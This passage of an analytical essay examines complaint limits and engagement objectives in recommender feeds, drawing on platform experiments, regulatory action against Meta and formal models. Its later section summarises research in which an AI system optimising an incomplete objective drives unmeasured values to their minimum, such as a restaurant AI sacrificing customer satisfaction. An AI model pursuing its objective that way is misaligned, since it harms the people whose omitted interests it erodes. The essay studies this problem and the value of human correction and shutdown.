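The company that has to meet a complaint limit usually also designs the complaint tool. In the two-user example with R at 0.030, suppose a redesign makes the tool so awkward that half the people who would have complained give up, which halves every complaint probability. Showing item 1 to both users now causes 0.025 expected complaints, so the limit no longer binds and B goes back to seeing item 1 on every visit.

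| | Old tool | Awkward tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected engagement | 0.526 | 0.550 |
| Expected complaints | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Complaints the old tool would have recorded | 0.030 | 0.050 |

The feed has got worse, and with the old tool complaints would have risen by 67%, but the company's figures show more engagement and 17% fewer complaints. This could happen without anyone planning it if a designer moved the button to tidy up a menu and the complaint model learned the lower probabilities the next time it trained on the logs.

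The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer an easy way to report illegal content, and in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had breached this duty. The law firm Slaughter and May lists the Commission's objections as unnecessary steps, extra demands on users and deceptive designs, or "dark patterns". According to a report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, the Commission thought the design could be "confusing and dissuading" and that Meta's mechanisms for flagging and removing illegal content "may be ineffective". Meta denied breaking the law. Heise's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* noted that preliminary findings are the last step before a possible penalty.

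No penalty followed. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, as it announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) describes the changes, which affect three of the four steps between a bad experience and a complaint:

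- Finding the tool: users will reach it in two clicks, compared with 11 to 20 before.
- Completing the process: Meta will fill in details such as the user's name and the post's address, and users will pick a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation.
- Deciding to complain: Meta will remove "emotionally manipulative" wording, including suggestions that users consult a lawyer before filing a report.

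The Commission has closed this part of its case, along with a part about appeals against moderation decisions, but is still investigating Meta over other matters, including misleading advertising and disinformation. The case establishes that for years two of the world's largest feeds had a reporting process that could take 20 clicks, and any count of those reports would have been far too low. It covers reports of illegal content, not lighter complaints such as hides, and it isn't evidence that Meta designed its forms to keep a count down.

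### Keeping the count comparable

A fixed limit on complaints gives a company a reason not to improve its complaint tool. If 5% of people quit at each click, 46% of those who start a 15-click report will finish it, compared with 90% for a two-click report. Cutting the clicks from 15 to two would almost double reports with no change in the feed, and the company would have to accept lower engagement to stay within the limit.

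The limit therefore has to change with the tool. A company could keep a random group of users on the old version for a few weeks while showing them the same kind of feed as everyone else. If the new tool drew 1.9 times as many complaints per user, the company would raise R to 1.9 times its old value to keep the feed about as cautious as before. If the test showed that a redesign had made complaining harder, the company would have to lower R. The adjustment is only approximate if the redesign affects some kinds of complaint more than others.

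The number of clicks a tool requires isn't a reliable way to judge it. Before 2015, Bejar's team at Facebook built a series of questions for teenagers who were having trouble with someone online. At first, 11% of the 13- and 14-year-olds who started it reached the end. The final version had more steps and covered more kinds of problem, and 82% finished it. Bejar's explanation is that teenagers will take extra steps if the steps help them. The company had dropped these tools by the time Bejar came back in 2019, so comparing complaints from before 2015 with those from 2019 would have been a poor way to judge the content.

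The definition of a complaint also needs to stay fixed. When the team added options that matched what had happened to people, such as someone being annoying, fewer reports needed review. Even with the same posts, a limit that counted only reports would have become easier to meet, while one that counted every negative response might have become harder to meet because more teenagers were completing the process.

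Bejar wants regulators to make companies publish, every quarter, how many people start a report, what percentage give up at each step and what percentage of reports lead to action. These figures would show whether the form discourages people from reporting, but they would not count anyone who never found it.

Surveys can reach those people. Instagram's survey of bad experiences asked a random sample of users about 22 issues, according to a planning document in an appendix from the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity. Instagram's other sources, including user reports and app store reviews, were hard to compare because the company collected and weighted them differently, according to the document. By comparing survey answers with complaints, a company could estimate c_ui for each kind of item and correct its complaint probabilities. If 20% of viewers in a survey said a kind of video had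 upset them and 0.1% complained about it, about 200 viewers would have been upset for every one who complained.

Surveys can also measure severity. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment in which changes to Instagram made the bullying that users reported less severe but no less common. A complaint count could easily miss that improvement, because a mild insult and a serious threat each add one to the total. But surveys, like complaints, depend on people noticing the problem, so both miss scam advertisements that people still believe.

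### Whether complaining changes the feed

People have more reason to complain if complaining works. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does on TikTok, using automated accounts on simulated phones. They ran the experiment five times for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting.

In the first phase, an account searched for sports betting, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in its "For You" feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Sports betting made up 44.5% of the videos, compared with 1.5% for an account that had shown no interests. The researchers then copied the account's history to new accounts by recording the data the app had sent to TikTok and resending it under the new names. Because these accounts had the same history, any later differences between their feeds would come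 mainly from what each account did next.

In the second phase, some of the copies skipped every video on the topic, while others watched each one and then marked it "Not interested". A preliminary test with cooking videos also included accounts that kept watching. After 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no history. The button worked even though these accounts had watched the videos first, which TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest.

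In the third phase, half of the copies started watching videos on the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if such an account then got significantly more of these videos than a matching account that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
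| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse isn't always a fault in the feed. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind. But if someone trying to stop gambling watches a few gambling videos in moments of weakness, that could undo a clear request. The lower relapse rate after "Not interested" may be due to how few videos on the topic those accounts were getting, which left them little to watch when they changed their behaviour.

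Real users would probably get weaker results. In the cooking test, an account that complained about every cooking video pressed the button about ten times in 200 videos. Very few of the Kuaishou users complained nearly that often. TikTok also puts "Not interested" behind the share menu or a long press, and advises users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". Kaplan and colleagues note that a change can be statistically significant and still fall short of what a user expected from pressing the button.

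Complaints don't always work elsewhere, either. About 8% of the Kuaishou users that De Toni and colleagues studied were shown a video they had already flagged. If people learn that complaining achieves nothing, they will stop, and the company's complaint count will fall. The count will also fall if complaining works and people no longer see what annoyed them, so a lower count alone doesn't show that the feed has improved.

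### When a better feed gets more complaints

Meta has tested a system that makes complaints easier and more specific. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi et al., 2026) describes how it uses language models to turn users' stated preferences into changes in their feeds. Users can type or speak a request, such as fewer political videos, or tap one of several suggested reasons that a model has written for the post on the screen. The system keeps a written profile of each user's likes and dislikes. Another model scores every candidate post against this profile. The system removes posts that score too low and ranks the rest by a weighted average of that score and the usual engagement prediction.

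The live test ran for several months with adults in the United States and Canada. It used only the suggested reasons, not typed or spoken requests. One group got the full system, and another got the new buttons, but the feed didn't act on them in the new way.

| Change from the ordinary feed | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the feedback options | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
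| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
| Consumption in new areas of interest | −0.03% (not significant) | +0.16% |

Dismissals didn't fall in the group that got only the new buttons. The drop seen when the feed also changed therefore almost certainly came from the changes to the feed, rather than from people tapping the new buttons instead of dismissing posts.

Taking the figures at face value, the buttons raised dismissals by 0.68%, and the new ranking then lowered them by about 2.4%, for a net fall of 1.7%. If the buttons had made complaining easy enough to raise dismissals by 10%, the same improvement in the feed would have left them 7.4% higher than before (1.10 × 0.976 = 1.074). A company with a fixed limit on dismissals would then have had to give complaints more weight in the ranking and lose engagement, although its users were seeing fewer posts they disliked. Clicks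 on the feedback options rose by 2.9% under the full system, so a limit that counted these clicks as complaints could also have become harder to meet while dismissals and dislikes were falling.

The paper also gives a reason to doubt complaint models that learn only from past behaviour. Xu and colleagues took Meta's existing model of the chance that a user would press "Show less" and compared its predictions for posts that fitted what users had said they wanted with its predictions for posts that didn't. The 90th percentile was 0.208 for the posts that fitted and 0.199 for those that didn't, so the model did not assign a higher chance of a complaint to posts that users had effectively asked not to see.

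But few people use such controls, which Xu and colleagues name as a key limitation. Users who rarely give feedback mostly get the ordinary ranking, even if they would have rejected many of the posts if asked.

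## What engagement measures and what it misses

The feed of a user who never presses a complaint button depends mostly on what the model maximises, Σ x_ui p_ui. So far p_ui has been the chance of a click or a similar action. Companies maximise clicks mainly because they need a number for every item. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a broader goal, such as keeping users entertained, can't be used to choose which post to show someone at a given moment. The number could stand for at least four different things.

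| Target | When the company finds out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A click | Within seconds | The headline promises more than the item delivers |
| Time spent | Within minutes | The user keeps scrolling out of habit |
| Later return | After days or months | The company can't tell which item brought the user back |
| What the user would endorse on reflection | Only if it asks | Few users answer, and the wording affects what they say |

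In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run, according to evidence Cunningham and colleagues collected. People at their workshop also thought that actions requiring more effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were better signs that a user would stay.

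Whether users come back later is harder to use in ranking because no single post clearly causes them to return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest search system that instead estimates the chance that a user will save an item and later revisit it, and moves items with a high chance towards the top. This ties a return visit to a particular item, but leaves out items people enjoyed without saving.

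*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) suggests finding out what users endorse on reflection by showing them a summary of the past month's recommendations and usage, giving them time to think, and asking how well these match their goals. Each answer covers a whole month, so it can't directly score a single post.

### When longer sessions are worse

Time spent would be a reasonable measure of value if people always stopped when they had had enough. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users who don't always stop, dividing each user into two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. In the model, System 2's preferences are what the user really wants.

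The user sees one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to system 2, but takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth W. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", the quality of a snack that is hard to stop eating.

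- Expected items per visit: 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Expected value to the user: (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part containing q covers the items the user wants, and the part containing p covers the extra ones. Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8. With p at zero, the user sees five items on average and gains 0.5 from each.

| Content | Expected items per visit | Value to the user |
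|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harder to stop (p = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Interesting for longer (p = 0, q = 0.833) | 6 | 3.0 |
| As hard to stop as the user will tolerate (p = 0.714) | 7.5 | 0 |
| Harder still (p = 0.75) | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

Making the content harder to stop and making it interesting for longer both raise the average visit from five items to six, but the first lowers the visit's value to the user by 40% and the second raises it by 20%. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell these changes apart. If it keeps increasing p, its figures improve until a visit is worth nothing to the user, who then suddenly quits.

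In this model, retention is a poor early warning that visits are becoming less valuable. As p rises from 0 to 0.714, a visit loses all its value, but the user keeps coming back because visiting is still no worse than the alternative. The extra items take up time but needn't be annoying, so the user may have no particular post to complain about.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, because the posts that are hardest to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. A visit is then worth most to the user at p = 0.5, where they see six items and get a value of 3.5. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.86, where the user sees almost 11 items and gets nothing from the visit. This user would be worse off if a company either removed everything moreish or maximised time.

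The model doesn't estimate how common any of this is on real platforms. It also assumes that people can predict the value of a visit accurately. Someone who overestimates it could keep coming back to an app that makes them worse off.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether ranking by engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. With the two sets mixed in random order, participants judged the emotions in each tweet, reported how it made them feel and said whether they wanted to see tweets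 like it.

The figures below compare the algorithm's choices with the chronological tweets. They are given in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied for the chronological tweets. The "out-group" is the other side in politics from the reader.

| Measure | Difference in the algorithm's tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
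| Hostility towards the author's out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted its political tweets less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the algorithmic feed.

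Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so in the study. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore create an echo chamber, where users mostly see views they already hold.

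This may be partly avoidable. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards an out-group, hostile content fell sharply and users saw no more from their own side than in the other two feeds. A platform also has far more than 20 tweets to choose from, and might find civil posts from the other side that a user would welcome.

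The study covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also answered right after reading each tweet, which allows less reflection than looking back over a month.

More recently, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 US users about their basic values, such as caring and tradition, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 with those the algorithm amplified. The gap was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

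Part of the problem may be which actions count as engagement. Users tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlation for replies was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues point out that the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If arguments explain the gap, X could narrow it by giving replies less weight while still ranking by engagement.

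The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues didn't test whether replies cause the gap. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which goes too far because the likes and reposts show the opposite pattern.

### The case for engagement

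The strongest evidence for ranking by engagement is that people use their feeds less without it. Time spent fell in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram tests. In an earlier Facebook test of a semi-chronological feed, it had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

Twitter ran a much longer test. Starting in June 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts off the algorithmic feed and compared them with another 4% that had it (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*). Accounts stayed in their groups permanently, so the results don't just reflect users' annoyance at a sudden change. After more than five years, the chronological group was seeing about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show substantially higher long-run retention in such experiments.

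People are free to stop using an app, so coming back for years is some evidence that they get something from it. Even in the model with two systems, users return only if they expect a visit to be worth their time. Engagement data also exist for almost every user, including the many who never answer a survey.

A chronological feed also has faults. In the 2020 tests, it increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Users also saw more political content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). On Twitter, the chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts.

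But these tests compared chronological feeds with the companies' full ranking systems, which also demote posts that look untrustworthy or abusive, so some of the benefit comes from those demotions. People with long experience of working in and studying large platforms similarly argued in Lawfare that focusing on engagement alone misdescribes how companies rank posts, and that a company that wants to last has to look after the health of its platform.

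An independent experiment suggests that higher engagement doesn't necessarily make people better off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on wellbeing but moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

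Switching the algorithm off had no comparable political effect, partly because people kept following accounts they had found through it. The lack of a detected effect on wellbeing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a study of this size could easily miss a small one. Cunningham and colleagues note that even large changes to ranking usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

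### When short and long tests disagree

Two older experiments show how a short test can favour the wrong feed. In one, Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, the parts of the score that promote or demote posts for reasons other than engagement. Removing the terms for clickbait and for pages full of advertisements made the most difference. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

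YouTube saw the same pattern in reverse when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change.

If Facebook and YouTube had judged these changes on activity alone after the usual one or two weeks, Facebook would probably have dropped its quality terms and YouTube would have kept promoting the tabloid videos. A likely explanation is that people click on a misleading headline straight away but take much longer to learn that such items disappoint them.

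YouTube's result comes from a 2017 book and Facebook's one-month figures from a 2019 document, so both describe feeds that have since changed a great deal. Newer published tests rarely run long enough to show a reversal. The X experiment lasted seven weeks, and Meta's recent test of a survey measure, described below, lasted two. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published research on how users' experience of a recommender changes over time, or on how long a change takes to have its full effect.

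Running every test for two years isn't practical. A ranking score can have hundreds of terms, and finding the weights that maximise retention would take many large, long experiments. Past data can give more precise estimates, but those estimates are biased because people who behave differently also differ in ways companies can't see. Companies therefore look for something they can measure today that predicts what users will do or think later.

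### Asking users instead

A company can ask a small random sample of users a question about a single post, train a model to predict the answers, and apply the predictions to everyone. In the allocation model, the chance of a favourable answer, s_ui, would replace p_ui, and nothing else would have to change.

Suppose A would rate item 1 highly with probability 0.7 and item 2 with probability 0.5, while for B the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. With no limit on complaints, the system would show item 1 to A and item 2 to B. That plan causes 0.025 expected complaints, so a limit of 0.030 would no longer bind. Expected clicks would be 0.52, slightly below the 0.526 expected from the plan that maximises clicks within the limit.

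In practice, companies add survey predictions to a score that still includes engagement. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The model raised precision, the share of predicted matches that users agreed with, from 48.3% under Meta's earlier rules for guessing interests to 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches were still wrong.

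Meta reports that in a test with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. It also reports better retention, but doesn't give a figure or say how long the test ran.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked users at Meta a different question: how likely were they to come back to the app for similar posts? They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and checked whether each person came back the next day. A model that used past behaviour and other data predicted this correctly 78% of the time, and adding the person's answer raised this to 83%. Asking whether a video matched the user's interests or was worth their time made no significant difference to the prediction.

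To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would answer "likely" or "very likely". A video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted chance is above 0.76. It gets a penalty if the chance is below 0.38, and the penalty grows as the chance falls. Its score doesn't change if the chance is between the two. They tested this for 14 days.

| Measure | Change |
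|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% |
| Like rate | +0.17% |
| Skip rate | −0.19% |
| Reported content | −1.4% |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% |

The gain in sessions is tiny, and with a margin of error of 0.026 it could be close to zero. Complaints fell much more. The survey may not account for all of that drop, because the model that predicts survey answers also uses signs of negative feedback as inputs. A company might have achieved some of the same reduction by putting more weight on predicted complaints.

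The published version of the paper limits its conclusions to the short term, despite the subtitle "Capturing Long-Term User Value in Recommendation Systems". Bakhshi and colleagues write that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish any longer-term value to users.

The question also measures whether people expect to return, which differs from whether they are glad to. Someone who opens the app every night and wishes they didn't could truthfully answer "very likely". In the two-system model, either system could produce this answer, so a feed that maximised such answers might still make visits longer and less valuable.

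### What surveys add and what they cost

The main advantage of a survey is that the company chooses whom to ask. Clicks and complaints come disproportionately from the most active users, while a random survey can also reach people who scroll past everything. It can cover skipped posts too. Meta asked users its question about returning even if they had not watched the video.

Many people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Meta corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, but this works only for differences Meta can measure, such as age or how much someone uses the app.

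Answers are also scarce, which makes them hard to predict. One platform at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. An optimiser that relied on these predictions would tend to pick items whose ratings the model overestimates, and a similar problem arises with complaint probabilities. This is a good reason to keep engagement in the score, at least until the predictions improve.

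Small changes in wording can greatly change survey answers. Workshop participants had often seen very different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Users also tend to choose four or five on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Companies can exploit this sensitivity by trying questions until one gives the ranking they already want. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been sensible, but it means the objective reflected the company's judgement as well as its users'.

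Users can also describe the feed they want in their own words. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for the social network Bluesky that turns a written request into a feed. A language model suggests sources and rules, which the user can edit, and then scores posts against them. In a study lasting several weeks, 15 users separated what they wanted to see from what they would normally click on. Some enjoyed building their feeds, but others found it hard work. Their comments suggested combining such a feed with one ranked by engagement.

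## Whether a complaint limit corrects an incomplete objective

Ranking by engagement leaves out much of what users care about, and surveys recover only part of it. A company might hope that a complaint limit makes up for the rest, so that the feed can maximise clicks without doing so at users' expense. That hope depends on four premises:

1. Harm leads to complaints in steady proportion, so half as many complaints means half as much harm.
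2. The predicted complaint probabilities still hold under the plan the system chooses.
3. Only the total number of complaints matters, whoever makes them.
4. Users and creators carry on as before once the limit is in force.

The premise about predictions often fails because an optimiser tends to select items whose complaint probabilities the model underestimates. The premise about totals fails when most complaints come from a few people. Better statistics and extra limits can partly fix both problems. It is harder to ensure that complaints stay proportional to harm and that behaviour doesn't change, because the first depends on harm that never reaches the complaint data and the second on content that nobody has made yet.

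### When a stricter limit does more harm

Suppose user B, from the two-user example, can also see a third item. It has an engagement probability of 0.24, a complaint probability of 0.005 and a 0.10 probability of causing harm that B doesn't report. It might be a glamorous holiday video that leaves B feeling worse about their own life but doesn't seem like something to complain about. No other item causes unreported harm.

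| Complaint limit | What B sees | Expected engagement | Unreported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Item 1 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 0.040 | Item 3 on 40% of visits, otherwise item 1 | 0.546 | 0.04 |
| 0.030 | Item 3 on 80% of visits, otherwise item 1 | 0.542 | 0.08 |
| 0.025 | Item 3 | 0.540 | 0.10 |

Item 2 drops out of B's feed because item 3 draws no more complaints and B is more likely to engage with it. Each tightening of the limit in the table increases unreported harm. At a limit of 0.030, the company sees complaints fall by 40% and engagement by only 1.5%, compared with about 4% when item 2 was the only alternative. But if each complaint stands for one bad experience, expected bad experiences more than double, from 0.050 to 0.110.

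Unreported harm rises whenever the items that a limit brings into the feed cause more of it than the items they replace. Whether total harm rises depends on a ratio:

unreported harm added ÷ complaints avoided

Moving B completely from item 1 to item 3 adds 0.10 unreported harm and avoids 0.025 complaints, so the ratio is 4. If a complaint and an unreported harm are equally bad, any ratio above 1 means the limit does more harm than good. If item 3 had only a 0.02 chance of unreported harm, the ratio would be 0.8. Unreported harm would still rise, but total harm would fall slightly.

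A complaint limit is riskiest when posts differ a lot in how readily the people they hurt complain, as the joke and the body-image video did. It helps when complaints and unreported harm rise and fall together. Suppose item 1 has a misleading headline. B complains about it on 3% of showings and feels cheated without complaining on another 15%. For item 3, the figures are 0.5% and 2.5%, so both items cause five unreported harms for each complaint. With the limit at 0.030, B's unreported harm falls by two-thirds, from 0.15 to (0.2 × 0.15) + (0.8 × 0.025) = 0.05, and B's complaints fall by the same proportion. Clickbait may often work like this, and Facebook's test of ranking by taps on the X both reduced the taps and improved survey answers.

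### Optimising for only some of what people value

The example with item 3 is a small case of a more general problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective covers only some of them. They prove that optimising such an objective eventually makes the person worse off, whichever attributes it covers, if these assumptions hold:

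- More of any attribute is better for the person.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- The system keeps going until its objective is as high as possible.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage.

The proof is by contradiction. If the system reached a final state with some omitted attribute still above its minimum, it could lower that attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. The objective would go up, so the state could not have been final. Any final state therefore has every omitted attribute at its minimum. That may do little damage if the minimum is tolerable, which is why the last assumption matters.

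Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can go below zero and the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Maximising an objective that includes only revenue and engagement quality can help at first, because the feed has little of either. The total would peak at 20 if all four attributes reached 5. But increasing those two still raises the objective past that point, and the feed ends up with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

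Suppose the company adds a minimum of 5 for community well-being. The feed ends at about 6.12, 6.12, 0 and 5, for a total of 17.2. The minimum helps, but diversity still falls to zero, because fixing one attribute leaves a smaller problem of the same form. A complaint limit can help this much only if complaints track well-being. In B's case the result was worse, because there was no unreported harm until the limit made item 3 the best choice.

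Feeds meet some of these assumptions well. Their objectives are incomplete, their slots and users' attention are limited, and a linear program finds the highest attainable value.

Other assumptions of the theorem are more doubtful. A feed can only be as bad as the worst items available, although people can make worse ones. A feed well below the trade-off curve can improve on several measures at once. Users also leave when their feeds get bad enough, so an objective that includes retention indirectly covers some of the omitted attributes. Companies also revise their objectives, as X often does with its ranking weights. The theorem is therefore better evidence about which attributes optimisation will tend to reduce than about how much damage a real feed will do.

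The theorem also covers only objectives that ignore some attribute completely, a limitation the philosopher Neth criticised. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines objectives that reward every attribute but at the wrong exchange rates. Fully optimising such an objective leads to a point where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. But some objective of this kind leads to each such point, however little people value it. In the paper's example, an AI system running a restaurant is rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The paper proves that such objectives exist, but leaves open how likely anyone is to end up with one. For a feed, the result means that the company would have to measure unreported harm and also give it roughly the right weight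 or limit.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to keep every attribute the objective omits at its starting level, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a full list of those attributes.

The second remedy is for the person to revise the objective regularly or switch the system off. In the worst case, only switching it off at once is safe, because the system could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. If the system sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its objective requires, the person can instead choose the attributes that matter most at the moment, let the system improve those for a short time, and then choose again. Each round helps as long as the system doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Combining the two remedies can eventually lead to the best possible state.

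### When users leave or change

The simplest way for complaints to fall without any improvement in the feed is for annoyed users to quit. Suppose 10,000 users each have 0.10 expected complaints a week and 90,000 have 0.01 each, for a total of 1,900. If half of the first group leave, expected complaints fall to 1,400. With the limit still at 1,900, the penalty on each complaint falls, and the system can allow the remaining users 36% more complaints than before.

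The preferences of users who stay may change. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) model a platform that never recommends harmful items, although users can find them elsewhere. At each step the user either picks a recommended item or rejects all the recommendations and chooses from everything on the internet. The platform maximises the chance of a click minus the chance of a harmful choice multiplied by a penalty, λ.

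If tastes are fixed, the best policy is to recommend the items the user likes most, whatever the penalty λ, because harm happens only when the user rejects the recommendations. Suppose the user accepts 80% of the time and 10% of their other choices are harmful. Then 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of all their choices are harmful, and the recommender can lower that share only by getting more clicks.

In the full model, the user's tastes move towards whatever they consume, while a pull towards their original tastes limits the drift. Recommending items that resemble harmful ones can now raise both clicks and harm. If acceptance rises to 85% but the harmful share of the user's other choices doubles to 20%, harm rises to 3%.

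Chee and colleagues prove that an obvious way to allow for this can end up arbitrarily far from the best policy. It finds the best recommendations for the user's current tastes, works out the tastes those recommendations would lead to, and repeats. Each round treats tastes as fixed when it chooses recommendations, so the penalty never has any effect. They therefore developed a method that accounts for how each change in the recommendations would change the user's eventual tastes. They compared the two methods in simulations based on film ratings, counting a film as harmful if its parental guide rated it "severe" in any category.

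| Genre | Clicks, repeated method | Clicks, new method | Harmful choices, repeated method | Harmful choices, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 77.4% | 81.0% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Adventure | 66.6% | 67.6% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Comedy | 68.4% | 71.7% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Fantasy | 66.2% | 64.9% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Sci-fi | 74.2% | 81.2% | 5.5% | 3.7% |

The new method did better on both measures in every genre except fantasy. The film preferences came from real ratings, but the way tastes changed was an assumption, so the results don't show how much recommendations change real people's tastes.

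A complaint limit would have no effect in this model, because the recommended items are harmless and the harm happens elsewhere. A feed that retrains its models on new logs and solves for a new plan also resembles the repeated method. It keeps adapting to the tastes it has helped to create, but never accounts for its own influence when choosing what to show.

Users can also protect themselves by clicking less. In simulations reported in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), simulated users who kept clicking at a fixed rate sometimes drifted so far from their original opinions that they ended up worse off, while those who clicked less over time avoided this. If many users did the same, engagement predictions trained on their earlier behaviour would become less accurate.

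### When creators respond

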